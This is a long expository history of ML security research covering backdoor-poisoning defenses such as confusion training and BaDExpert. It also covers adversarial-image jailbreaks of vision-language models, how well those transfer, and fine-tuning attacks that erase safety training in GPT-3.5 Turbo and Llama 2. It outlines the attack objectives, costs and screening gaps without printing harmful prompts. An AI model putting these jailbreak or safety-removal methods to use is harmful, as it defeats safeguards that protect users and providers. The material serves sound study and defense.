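The clustering defenses that the adaptive attacks had evaded all looked for traces of poison in a network already trained as usual. In a follow-up paper presented at USENIX Security in 2023, Qi and colleagues called this approach "post-hoc" and argued that it wastes the defender's main advantage. Attackers can do nothing more once they have planted their samples, while the defender can train on the data in any way and as often as necessary. They therefore proposed "proactive" detection, in which the defender chooses a training procedure that forces poisoned samples to behave differently from clean ones.

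### Letting the attack proceed, or interfering with it

Qi and colleagues wrote the two approaches as versions of one problem, in which the true-positive rate is the share of poisoned samples flagged and the false-positive rate the share of clean ones:

post-hoc: train as usual, then choose the decision rule that maximizes the true-positive rate, with a false-positive rate of at most ε

proactive: choose the training procedure and the decision rule together, with the same aim and the same limit

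They pointed out that the best proactive detector can't be worse than the best post-hoc one, which follows trivially because a defender who can choose any training procedure can choose the usual one. More usefully, the network doesn't have to be accurate, because the defender will use it only to sort the data and will train another network on what remains. The procedure can therefore ruin the first network's ordinary accuracy, as long as it exposes the poisoned samples.

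Post-hoc detectors, such as clustering and STRIP, depend on a side effect of training that the defender doesn't control. STRIP, by Gao and colleagues, perturbs each image and flags those for which the network's confidence stays unusually high. On CIFAR-10, it caught less than 1% of the poisoned samples from each of the Princeton group's two adaptive attacks.

### How confusion training works

The group's own proactive detector is called confusion training. Its threat model lets the attacker alter up to half of the training set and know both the network's design and the defense, but not control the training. The defender has a small set of pictures known to contain no triggers. For CIFAR-10 there were 2,000 of these, compared with 50,000 suspect pictures. The basic procedure is:

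1. Train a network on the suspect data as usual. It learns the backdoor along with the ordinary labels.
2. Draw a batch of suspect pictures with the labels they came with, and a batch of trusted pictures.
3. Give each trusted picture a random label other than its true one.
4. Move the weights one small step to lower the combined loss given below.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times (6,000 in the main tests), drawing new random labels each time.
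6. Flag every suspect picture to which the network still gives its listed label.

With ℓ for the usual loss, the combined loss is

[ ℓ(suspect pictures, listed labels) + (λ − 1) · ℓ(trusted pictures, random wrong labels) ] / λ

The researchers set λ to 20, so the wrong labels had 19 times the weight of the listed ones.

Suppose that a network sorts traffic signs into ten kinds, and the suspect data contain an ordinary stop sign labeled "stop". The network trains on suspect batches, where stop signs are labeled "stop", and on heavily weighted trusted batches, where they are given any of the other nine labels. If stop signs are equally common in both, the loss is lowest when the network gives "stop" a probability of 5% and each of the other labels about 10.6%. Its top answer then doesn't match the listed label, so the defender keeps the picture.

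An attacker might add a yellow square to a picture of a stop sign and label the picture "speed limit". The network learns to link the square with "speed limit" in step 1, and the suspect batches keep reinforcing that link. The wrong labels on the trusted pictures never contradict it, because none of those pictures contains a yellow square. The network therefore still predicts "speed limit", which matches the listed label, so the defender removes the picture.

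This arithmetic only roughly describes a real network, but it shows why the random labels must exclude the true one. If they included it, the trusted batches would give each of the ten labels 9.5%, and "stop" would get another 5% from the suspect batches. The correct label would rank highest, so the defender would flag the ordinary stop sign. Qi and colleagues similarly explained that excluding the true label makes the network worse than random guessing on clean pictures, so the false-positive rate can fall below one in ten with ten labels.

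The labels change at every step so that the network can't memorize them. If the wrong labels were fixed, a large network could memorize 2,000 of them and still label everything else correctly. It would then match the listed label on almost every suspect picture, and the defender would flag the whole data set.

The defender needs to know each trusted picture's true label to exclude it, but can get it from the network in step 1 instead of labeling the pictures by hand. That network is accurate on pictures without the trigger, because a backdoor that hurt ordinary accuracy would reveal the attack.

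The final test is almost the same as the crudest membership attack in Song's work, and the group called the confused network an "inference model" after such attacks. In this test, a match between the network's prediction and a picture's listed label suggests that the picture is poisoned.

### Repeated rounds

One round leaves some clean pictures that the network still fits, so the researchers ran six. After each of the first five, they ranked the entire training set by loss and kept the pictures with the lowest losses. They kept half of the full set after the first round, then a fifth, a 25th, a 50th and a hundredth. Each new round starts by training on the smaller set. For CIFAR-10, this reduces the set from 50,000 pictures to 500. If 150 are poisoned and all of them are kept, the poisoned share rises from 0.3% to 30%. The backdoor becomes easier to learn and the ordinary labels harder,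 so the last network separates poisoned pictures from clean ones better than the first. The defender then applies that network to the whole original data set.

A last step reduces the number of clean pictures removed by mistake. For each label, the defender divides the pictures into those the network fits and those it doesn't, and checks whether two bell curves describe the network's internal representations of them much better than one. If not, the defender removes nothing from that label. Like the clustering defenses, the method looks for separation between clean and poisoned pictures inside a network, but it first trains the network to produce that separation.

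The extra rounds take fairly little computation because the sets shrink quickly. On one graphics processor, cleaning CIFAR-10 with confusion training took 150 minutes, compared with 77 for Spectral Signature.

Qi and colleagues also analyzed a simple case mathematically, using a linear classifier and two classes that follow bell curves. The suspect pictures of each class push the weights one way, the mislabeled trusted pictures push them the other way, and the two effects roughly cancel. The trigger lies along directions that the trusted pictures don't use, so nothing cancels its effect. In this setting, training for the right number of steps makes both kinds of error very rare. The proof is a sketch that relies on approximate cancellation, and the group said it gives no security guarantee for neural networks.

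### What it caught

The main tests covered eleven attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on the German traffic signs. The researchers tried to use only as much poison as each attack needed to work well, because small amounts are harder to find. In all 20 settings, confusion training flagged more than 90% of the poison, and the trigger worked less than 5% of the time on a new network trained on the remaining data. The table shows the results for some of the harder attacks.

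| Data and attack | Poison flagged | Clean pictures flagged | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 96.5% | 0.3% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, TaCT | 100% | 1.5% | 99.6% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Patch | 96.0% | 2.8% | 100% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 96.2% | 3.5% | 84.8% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, TaCT | 98.5% | 2.4% | 99.8% | 1.9% |
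| Traffic signs, Adaptive-Patch | 94.2% | 2.6% | 53.4% | 0.2% |
| Traffic signs, Adaptive-Blend | 98.3% | 1.6% | 93.9% | 0.3% |

Because poison is rare, even a small false-positive rate can mean that most of the removed pictures are clean. Against Adaptive-Blend, with 150 poisoned pictures among 50,000, the defender removes about 144 poisoned pictures and more than 1,700 clean ones. That is acceptable for cleaning a data set but would be a poor basis for accusing anyone who had contributed a flagged picture. Running the method on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 also lowered the accuracy of the network trained afterwards from 94.1% to 92.2%.

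Each of the eleven defenses in the main comparison failed against at least one of the three attacks designed to hide in internal representations, on at least one of the two data sets. The researchers counted a defense as failing if the attack still succeeded at least 20% of the time. On CIFAR-10, however, NAD, which retrains the network with help from a cleaner copy, stopped all three attacks, though it lowered accuracy by about seven points or more. DBD, which first learns features without using the labels, also stopped all three there, but a clean-label attack and the Dynamic attack still succeeded against it about 90% of the time.

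Interfering with training also predated the Princeton work. In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed ABL, which uses the speed at which networks learn backdoors to isolate some of the poisoned samples during training, then makes the network unlearn them. The three hidden attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded at least 95% of the time against ABL, probably because a network takes longer to learn a trigger when the pictures containing it don't all carry the same label. The Princeton group's contribution was to build a detector that works by interfering with training.

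The group also tested two much larger data sets. On ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, confusion training flagged at least 99.5% of the poisoned pictures and only 0.1% of the clean ones. Qi and colleagues suspected that it flagged so few clean pictures because a large, complicated data set is harder to memorize while the random labels interfere. They cleaned the data with a small ResNet-18, then trained a much larger vision transformer on what remained. The transformer was more than 80% accurate, and the trigger never worked on it. The ImageNet tests used only three ordinary attacks and none of the adaptive ones.

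The other large test used Ember, a dataset on Windows programs with 600,000 labeled training examples. Severi and colleagues had shown how to poison such data so that a classifier labels malicious programs as harmless. Confusion training found at least 99.8% of the poisoned samples and cut the attacks' success rates from 84.0% and 62.1% to zero. It needed no knowledge of what a trigger looks like in a program, because it tests only whether the network still fits the listed label.

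### Where it needs help

The main practical requirement is a set of trusted pictures. The set can be small, and Qi and colleagues suggested that defenders could take their own photographs. But when they reduced it from 2,000 pictures to 250, the false-positive rate rose to as much as 21.4%, because such a small set represents the clean data poorly and the network keeps fitting many clean samples. Detection of Adaptive-Patch's poison fell to 84.3%. The networks trained afterwards still reached more than 91% accuracy, and no attack succeeded more than 5.2% of the time, so removing a fifth of CIFAR-10's pictures does little harm. It might do more harm in a task with few examples of some labels.

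The trusted set must also be clean. If an attacker got enough triggers into it, confusion training would give them random labels too, which would weaken the link between trigger and target label that it relies on. *Mellivora Capensis* (2024) also exposes poisoned samples by making the network unlearn clean ones, but it tries to avoid depending on a separate trusted set to select them.

Detection worked reliably with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, even after the researchers tuned the settings for each. They attributed the failures to these two being harder to train. VGG16 lacks the shortcuts between layers that make deep networks easier to train, and DenseNet121 is very deep. A defender can avoid the problem by cleaning the data with one network and training another for use. Detection also became less reliable against four attacks, including both of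 the group's own, when only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned.

### How the authors attacked their own defense

Confusion training assumes that a network can still learn the backdoor after it has lost the ordinary labels. An attacker could try to make the backdoor depend on those labels. Qi and colleagues tested this with an older "all-to-all" attack, in which the trigger shifts every picture to the next label, so a triggered picture from class 3 is labeled as class 4. The network has to recognize what the picture shows to apply this rule. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the defense still found 86.6% of the poisoned samples, and the attack succeeded only 5.7% of the time after cleaning. The researchers suggested that triggered pictures remain unlike any clean ones, so the network can fit them without applying the rule.

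Their second idea was a trigger that adds nothing to the picture. Most triggers leave marks that clean data lack, which makes poisoned pictures easy to fit. Members of the group had already built a backdoor triggered by rotation, so a tilted picture gets the attacker's label. Confusion training found 83.6% of the poisoned pictures, leaving about 80 of the 500 in the data. These were too few to keep the backdoor working, and its success rate after cleaning was 7.2%.

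Both attacks lowered detection below the 90% of the main tests, so the researchers had correctly identified where the defense was vulnerable. But they took both attacks from earlier papers and didn't search for a trigger that would defeat confusion training, or keep adjusting an attack until it worked, as Tramèr and colleagues had recommended in 2020. By that standard, the test was weaker than the researchers' own test of the clustering defenses a year earlier. They acknowledged that the method has no guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks might follow.

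### Triggers made of ordinary features

According to *ASSET* (2023), a paper by other researchers, confusion training falls short when a clean-label attack uses a trigger closely entangled with the features of the target label. A trigger for "speed limit" might consist of faint patterns that the network already treats as evidence of a speed limit sign. Clean speed limit signs contain similar patterns, so the random labels disrupt the network's response to the trigger along with everything else. *ASSET* also uses a small trusted set, but it replaces the random labels with opposite training objectives for the trusted and suspect data.

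Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed an attack of this kind, called Grond, in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*. The attacker first trains a network on clean data and uses projected gradient descent to find one faint pattern that pushes all kinds of pictures toward the target label. The pattern changes each brightness value by at most 8 on the 255-point scale. The attacker adds it only to pictures that already belong to the target label, so every label in the poisoned data is correct. Xu and colleagues report that Grond resists confusion training.

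Grond's attacker is more powerful than the one Qi and colleagues considered, because this attacker also trains the network and supplies it to the victim. After each pass through the data, the attacker finds the units that respond too strongly to small changes and replaces their weights with the average for their layer. This spreads the backdoor across the network and protects it from defenses that search for a few suspicious units. Confusion training trains its own networks from the data, so its failure against Grond is probably due to the trigger, for the reason given in *ASSET*, and not to these weight changes.

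### BaDExpert: extracting the backdoor from a finished network

Confusion training can't help someone who downloads a finished network and never sees its training data. Xie, Qi and colleagues adapted the idea to this case in *BaDExpert* (2023, published at ICLR 2024). Their method checks each picture that a user submits and rejects those that seem to contain a trigger.

The defender copies the suspect network, shifts each label in a small set of clean pictures to the next one in the list, and briefly trains the copy on these wrong labels at a low learning rate. The copy, which Xie and colleagues called the backdoor expert, soon loses the ability to classify ordinary pictures but still responds to the trigger. If the original network and the expert give a picture the same label, the picture probably contains the trigger, because that is all the expert still recognizes.

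The defender also trains a second copy on the same pictures with their correct labels, which tends to weaken the backdoor and preserve ordinary accuracy. If the original network answers y, the picture's score is

score = (second copy's probability for y) / (expert's probability for y)

and the defender rejects pictures with low scores. Suppose the original labels an ordinary stop sign "stop". The second copy gives "stop" a probability of 0.95 and the expert gives it 0.02, so the score is 47.5. When the sign has a yellow square, the original answers "speed limit". If the second copy gives that label 0.40 and the expert 0.90, the score is only 0.44.

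BaDExpert extracts the network's response to the trigger rather than the trigger itself, so it doesn't need to assume anything about the trigger's shape. Neural Cleanse, by contrast, works poorly when the trigger covers the whole picture. Against twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert cut the average success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. NAD cut the success rate almost as far, to 6.7%, but lowered accuracy by 7.2 points, so BaDExpert's main advantage was that it harmed ordinary use less. On ImageNet, with about 6,000 clean pictures, BaDExpert kept the success rate of every attack tested below 5% and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

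Xie and colleagues tested their defense, BaDExpert, harder than the group had tested confusion training. They measured detection by the AUROC, the chance that the detector rates a random triggered picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and BaDExpert averaged 99.0% in the main tests. It stayed above 99% against Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch, and fell to 95.5% against an all-to-all attack. They then designed an attack against BaDExpert that optimizes the trigger so that the expert responds to it as little as possible. This reduced the AUROC to 87.0%, the lowest among the seven adaptive attacks they tried, but it also weakened the trigger, which succeeded 73.5% of the time even without the defense.

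They described the defense as showing "considerable resilience", but an AUROC of 87.0% doesn't establish how many of those triggered pictures a user would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate.

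## 2023: Adversarial images that jailbreak language models

By mid-2023, developers were building language models that accept pictures as well as text. Researchers had been altering pictures to mislead neural networks for ten years, and members of Mittal's group now tried the same techniques on aligned models. In *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2023), they reported that a single altered picture could make such a model comply with many kinds of harmful request. Qi, Panda and Mittal wrote the paper with Kaixuan Huang and Mengdi Wang of Princeton and Peter Henderson, then at Stanford.

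### A familiar attack with a broader aim

In a vision-language model, a vision encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, a connector converts these into the form that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them with the user's text to generate a reply. In MiniGPT-4, the open model that the Princeton researchers studied most closely, a picture takes up as much of the input as 32 words or word fragments. All three steps are differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel affects the probability of a given reply.

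The attack uses a small collection of hateful sentences, y₁ to yₘ, and looks for a picture x that makes the model as likely as possible to write them:

minimize over x: −[ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x) + … + log p(yₘ | x) ]

The researchers solved this with projected gradient descent. In the bounded version, they started from a photograph of a panda and limited how much each brightness value could change. In the unbounded version, they started from random noise and let every pixel take any value. Someone who jailbreaks a model for their own use has nobody to hide the changes from, so the picture doesn't have to look normal.

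All of these techniques came from research on classifiers, as did the practice of attacking one model with white-box access and then trying the result on others. Earlier work had also made a single change work for many inputs. Sitawarin and his coauthors had optimized each traffic sign for many views, and other researchers had found patterns that fool a classifier when added to most pictures.

The objective was new. An attack on a traffic-sign classifier directly raises the probability of the label the attacker wants. Here, the attacker optimizes the image to raise the probability of sentences that don't answer any harmful request, then submits the finished image with requests that weren't used in the optimization.

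Qi and his coauthors took this idea from prompt tuning, a method from language-model research. Prompt tuning adapts a model to a new task, often with few examples, by adjusting only its input and leaving its weights unchanged. They reasoned that a few hateful sentences might similarly push an aligned model into a generally harmful mode. The most original part of the attack therefore came more from language-model research than from the group's earlier work.

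### Why pixels are easier to search than words

As with classifiers, an attacker can adjust every brightness value in a picture at once, in the direction the gradient indicates. With text, the attacker has to replace one whole word with another. The gradient usually points somewhere between words, and the nearest word may have a very different effect. The attacker has to pick promising replacements, run the model on each and keep the best, because trying every word in a 10,000-word vocabulary at one position would take 10,000 runs.

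Images also give an attacker far more possible inputs than text does. Qi and colleagues calculated that a 224-by-224-pixel image can take about 10 to the power of 362,507 forms, while 32 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 allow only 10¹²⁸ combinations. The larger set probably contains more inputs that jailbreak the model. Size alone doesn't make them easier to find, but an attacker can follow the gradient toward them.

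To compare text and image attacks directly, the researchers optimized text that took up as much of MiniGPT-4's input as the picture did. This took about 12 times as much computation, and the loss stayed higher than for even the most tightly limited picture. They noted that no theory guarantees the image attack's advantage and that better methods of searching text might reduce it.

### What the pictures did to MiniGPT-4

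The researchers wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories, sampled ten replies to each, and judged by hand whether each reply was harmful in the way requested. They also gave the model 1,225 text openings from the RealToxicityPrompts benchmark, chosen because models tend to continue them offensively. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored the continuations for six attributes, such as threats and profanity. The last column of the table shows how many continuations scored above 0.5 on at least one attribute.

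| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence or crime | Hostility to humanity | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% | 34.8% |
| Changes up to 16 of 255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 53.6% |
| Changes up to 32 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% | 59.4% |
| Changes up to 64 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% | 67.2% |
| Unbounded picture | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% | 66.0% |
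| Adversarial text | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% | 54.8% |

The sentences used to optimize the images contained only identity attacks and hostility to humanity, but the images also increased disinformation and violent content in the replies. In another test, which used 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful replies, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 9.4% of replies when the prompts came with an ordinary picture and 21% to 25% when they came with an adversarial one. A few of the flagged replies gave instructions for self-harm, which the optimization sentences did not mention.

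The adversarial text was weaker than the unbounded image in every column. It even halved the model's compliance with requests about violence, perhaps because unrelated words before a request can confuse it.

The hand-judged figures are rough. The percentages for hostility to humanity imply that the category had only three instructions, or 30 replies, so the difference between 53.3% and 73.3% is six replies. MiniGPT-4 also had weak safeguards to begin with, since it complied with about half of the requests for disinformation or violence when the picture was harmless. LLaVA, another vision-language model, provides better evidence that alignment training doesn't stop the attack. The researchers built it on a version of Llama 2 with much stronger safety training, but it still produced toxic continuations 52.3% of the time with the best adversarial picture, compared with 9.2% with an ordinary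 one.

Toxicity is also an imperfect measure of a jailbreak. An insulting reply counts as toxic even if it wouldn't help anyone do harm, and clear instructions for a crime may contain no offensive words. Qi and colleagues acknowledged that there is no agreed standard for judging replies by hand and presented their evaluation as a proof of concept.

### The purification test

The researchers doubted that the main defenses for classifiers would work against these attacks. Adversarial training and certified defenses require too much computation for models of this size, and most are designed for models that choose from a fixed list of labels, while a language model can write anything. Many also only protect against small changes to an image, and this attacker doesn't need to keep the changes small.

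They tested a defense called DiffPure instead. It adds random noise to each picture to mask the adversarial pattern, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise. The table shows the share of toxic continuations on MiniGPT-4 after purification with three amounts of noise. With the ordinary picture and no purification, 34.8% of continuations were toxic.

| Adversarial picture | No purification | Least noise | Medium noise | Most noise |
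|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes up to 16 | 53.6% | 49.8% | 37.5% | 48.1% |
| Changes up to 32 | 59.4% | 48.8% | 32.7% | 36.1% |
| Changes up to 64 | 67.2% | 29.9% | 37.1% | 39.3% |
| Unbounded | 66.0% | 33.8% | 32.8% | 31.0% |

Qi and colleagues concluded that all three noise levels were effective. Most combinations support this, but against the most tightly limited picture, two of the three levels left toxicity at about 48% to 50%. In those two cases, identity attacks fell from 8.4% of continuations to 4.0% or less, close to the 2.7% for the ordinary picture, while profanity hardly changed. Purification may have removed the attack but produced a picture that happened to encourage swearing. The researchers could have checked this by purifying the ordinary panda picture too, but they reported no such test.

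Qi and colleagues warned that "more delicate adaptive attacks" might defeat purification, but they didn't try one. They made every image in their test to attack a model without the defense. Bhagoji and his coauthors called this kind of attacker "vanilla" in the group's 2017 paper, and they went on to attack their defended classifiers directly. An adaptive attacker would calculate gradients through the noise and the diffusion model, averaging over many random draws. This takes much more computation, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had already described the principle in a 2018 paper that Qi and colleagues cite.

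The missing adaptive test matters less than it would in a paper proposing a defense, because Qi and colleagues neither invented DiffPure nor claimed that it solved the problem. They also pointed out that an attacker running an open model can leave the defense out. Still, the paper is poor evidence that the group's habit of adaptive testing carried over to language models, since they warned about an adaptive attacker but left the test to others.

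### Two other papers from the same summer

Qi and his coauthors write that their paper went online shortly before two others that used adversarial examples for jailbreaks. The first was *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023), by a team largely from Google DeepMind. The team treated alignment training as a defense and asked whether it would withstand an attacker. One member was Florian Tramèr, who had led the 2020 re-test of thirteen defenses.

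Carlini and colleagues first tried existing text attacks, the best of which made Vicuna, an aligned language model, produce a chosen offensive phrase at most 8% of the time. Alignment training might have made the model robust, or the attack might have been too weak to find inputs that worked. To find out which, they built test cases that they knew had a solution. They ran the older model GPT-2 on as many as a million short strings, looking for one that made it write an unlikely word, and then tested whether the attacks could find any string with the same effect. The better attack solved only 11.1% of these cases, and 30.6% when it could use ten times as much text. Its failure against Vicuna was therefore weak evidence that Vicuna was robust.

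The team used gradient descent to alter an image's pixels and made MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and a third open model produce the chosen phrase every time. They wrote that LLaVA was ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the average changes they report suggest a factor of three to five (0.86 in Euclidean length for LLaVA and 2.5 to 3.9 for the others).

This success rate isn't comparable with Princeton's figures because Carlini and his coauthors made each picture for a particular phrase and counted any reply that contained it, while the Princeton researchers made one picture for many requests and judged whole replies. The Princeton researchers set the harder task. In the DeepMind-led paper, Carlini and his coauthors were more careful about what a failed attack proves, which had been Carlini's concern since 2017.

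Since pictures could make these models misbehave, Carlini and colleagues conjectured that text could too, if there were a better way to search for it. In July 2023, Zou, Wang and colleagues described such a method in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Using two sizes of Vicuna, they optimized a single string of text to be added after many different harmful requests, and reported that it also worked on ChatGPT, Bard and Claude, whose weights they didn't have. The project came from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety, according to the university's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*. Carlini and Milad Nasr coauthored both papers, so the two concurrent projects were connected to each other, though independent of Princeton.

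Many other researchers had the same idea. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) lists more than a dozen other papers from 2023 and 2024 on attacking vision-language models, most of them with optimized images. One was by Christian Schlarmann and Matthias Hein. Hein had worked with Mittal and Sehwag on RobustBench. Princeton was early, but researchers with a background in adversarial examples could arrive at this attack in several ways within a few months.

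### How the researchers describe the move

Qi's website lists the visual jailbreak paper under both his work on adversarial examples and his newer work on alignment, which he attributes to the arrival of large general-purpose models. He also says that OpenAI cited the paper in its safety documentation for GPT-4 with vision.

In their paper, Qi and colleagues wrote that they wanted to examine the security consequences of adding vision to language models. They connected alignment to adversarial examples, a problem researchers had failed to solve in ten years, by asking how anyone could align a model in a hostile environment without solving that problem first. They also addressed policymakers, some of whom were considering whether regulation should require standard alignment training, and argued that training on text doesn't automatically protect a model against images.

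The older patch research had some influence too, since the acknowledgements thank Chong Xiang and Tong Wu, two of the researchers behind PatchCURE, for their help and discussions. In Princeton Engineering's report on a later paper about alignment, Mittal said that the group had identified several attacks and could look for common patterns in them and perhaps develop robust defenses. His comment doesn't explain why the group took up language models.

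Zico Kolter, one of Zou's coauthors, described a similar path in a December 2023 talk, *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. He said that he had studied adversarial attacks for a long time and thought he had finished with them, but "just when you think you're out, they pull you back in". Carlini and Tramèr had also worked on classifiers before language models. Researchers who had studied adversarial examples commonly made this move, whatever their university.

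### Pictures that work on only one model

The Princeton images did much worse in the transfer tests. Qi and colleagues made four images for each of three models, three with different limits on the changes and one with no limit, and tried them on the other two models. InstructBLIP is another vision-language model that, like MiniGPT-4, uses Vicuna. The table gives the share of continuations that were toxic.

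| Made for | Tested on | Ordinary picture | Best of the four | Other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 57.5% | 50.7–56.5% |
| InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 52.4% | 37.2–49.5% |
| LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | 34.8% | 44.8% | 29.7–31.5% |
| LLaVA | InstructBLIP | 34.2% | 46.5% | 33.7–35.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA | 9.2% | 17.9% | 6.5–12.3% |
| InstructBLIP | LLaVA | 9.2% | 20.6% | 6.6–10.1% |

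The paper's main text gives only the best result for each pair of models and describes a consistent, significant increase. The other results are in an appendix. Every adversarial picture transferred to some extent between MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP, which both use Vicuna and the same type of vision encoder. When LLaVA was the source or the target, 7 of the 16 results were below the figure for an ordinary picture.

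Schaeffer and colleagues studied the question on a much larger scale, with more than 40 open vision-language models. They optimized images on pairs of harmful requests and helpful answers, and had a language model judge whether each reply was harmful and useful. Every image jailbroke the model it was made for, whether or not that model's language component had been safety-trained. Almost none worked on any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or language model. One image optimized against eight models at once jailbroke all eight but no others.

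The researchers found that the pictures transferred only between near-copies of a model. When two models started from identical weights and one was trained on additional data, a picture made for one model raised the other's score for harmful and useful replies from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model it was made for. Pictures made to attack eight near-copies together transferred almost completely to a ninth, but an attacker rarely has that many near-copies of a commercial model. The researchers stressed that transferable pictures might exist, although they had largely failed to find them.

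Schaeffer's team classed the Princeton transfer as partial because it raised toxicity without fully jailbreaking the other models. They more strongly criticized a 2024 paper by Niu and colleagues, who had reported successful transfer but counted any reply that didn't begin with a stock refusal as a success. When Schaeffer's team gave one of the target models Niu's example request without a picture, the model produced nearly the same harmful answer.

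The large number of adjustable pixels makes pictures easy to optimize, and it may also explain why they transferred poorly. An attacker can find a picture that exploits the peculiarities of one model, or of eight, without finding anything that models have in common. Consistent with this, jailbreaking eight models took about as many steps as jailbreaking one. A short string of text leaves less room for such solutions, which might be why Zou's text transferred better, although Schaeffer and colleagues note that later work questioned how widely such strings apply.

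Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, proposed another explanation. Suppose that two networks give the same output for every input, but the second stores its internal representation in a rotated form. If r is the first network's representation and w the weights that turn it into an output, the output is w·r. Changing the input affects both networks equally. Adding a change δ directly to the representation shifts the first network's output by w·δ but the second's by w·(Qδ), where Q is the rotation. For a random rotation and the most damaging δ, the second effect is on average zero, and its typical size relative to the first is

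√( 2 / (πH) )

where H is the number of values in the representation. With 4,096 values, that is about 1.2%, and it's as likely to help the model as to harm it.

Gupta and colleagues argued that a picture acts on a vision-language model much like a change to its internal representation, because the connector feeds the picture into the language model without turning it into words. Text they optimized against two vision-language models jailbroke some other models up to 100% of the time but failed completely on others. Pictures transferred between models only when the models' representations of them were already closely aligned. The mathematics is only an illustration, because real models don't differ by a random rotation. But the account fits the Princeton table, where the two most similar models shared their weaknesses.

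Attackers have since made some progress. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes UltraBreak, a method that makes one picture for all requests and succeeded 32.26% of the time on average against closed commercial models. The researchers left out the most harmful requests for ethical reasons and to avoid being banned by the providers, so the figure doesn't show how often the picture would work for those requests. They compared UltraBreak with FigStep, which puts the harmful request into the picture as written text and so needs a new picture for each request, but no gradients. By September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) claimed highly transferable attacks on leading commercial models, but these attacks make a model misdescribe a picture rather than answer requests it would normally refuse.

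There is much less doubt that adversarial images work when the attacker has white-box access. The Princeton researchers, Carlini's team and Schaeffer's team all jailbroke every open vision-language model they attacked. But someone who has the weights doesn't need an adversarial image, because they can train the model until it stops refusing.

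## 2023–2025: Fine-tuning as an attack on safety training

The group's backdoor research had assumed an attacker who controls some of the training data but not the training itself. By 2023, anyone could be in much the same position with a leading language model through fine-tuning, which adapts a finished model to a particular job by training it further on a small set of examples. Meta had released the weights of its Llama 2 models for anyone to fine-tune. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo secret but would fine-tune the model on examples that customers uploaded.

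Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested whether aligned models still refuse harmful requests after fine-tuning. Their attacker chooses the examples and leaves the rest to the standard training procedure. If uᵢ is a user's message and aᵢ the reply the attacker wants, fine-tuning changes the weights θ to

minimize over θ: −[ log p(a₁ | u₁; θ) + … + log p(aₘ | uₘ; θ) ]

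The visual jailbreak had nearly the same objective as the fine-tuning attack, but the attacker there changed the pixels of an image instead of the model's weights. A fine-tuning attacker also has more control than an ordinary data poisoner, because they can supply the whole data set.

### Three levels of risk

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5.

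At the first level of risk, the training examples are openly harmful. At the second, they contain nothing offensive but train the model to present itself as an assistant that always obeys. At the third, nobody intends harm, and developers use ordinary datasets to make models more helpful. Alpaca and Dolly contain general instructions and answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about pictures.

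| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before | GPT-3.5 Turbo, after | Llama 2, before | Llama 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| 10 identity examples | 0% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.2% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

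Training on ten harmful examples cost less than 20 cents through OpenAI's service and took only five weight updates for Llama 2. The models then complied with test requests that were not in the training data, so they had not just memorized the examples. They also remained capable at ordinary tasks.

The starting rates differ because each data set came with its own standing instructions, which the researchers gave the model both before and after training. In the identity examples, the instructions to obey had no effect on the original models, so the fine-tuning caused the change.

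The rise was smaller with ordinary data, but it could affect many more people. Qi and his coauthors gave the example of a company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren and assumes its safety training is still intact. They suggested that training on new material may overwrite earlier training, or that training a model to be more helpful may weaken its refusals. Malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the worst affected categories.

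### Checking the data, the training and the result

A company that sells fine-tuning could inspect the uploaded data. OpenAI already did this in 2023, but its screening let through all 100 harmful examples. Better screening was possible, because the researchers' GPT-4 judge gave each one the highest harmfulness score. Neither that judge nor any other tool the researchers tried flagged the identity examples.

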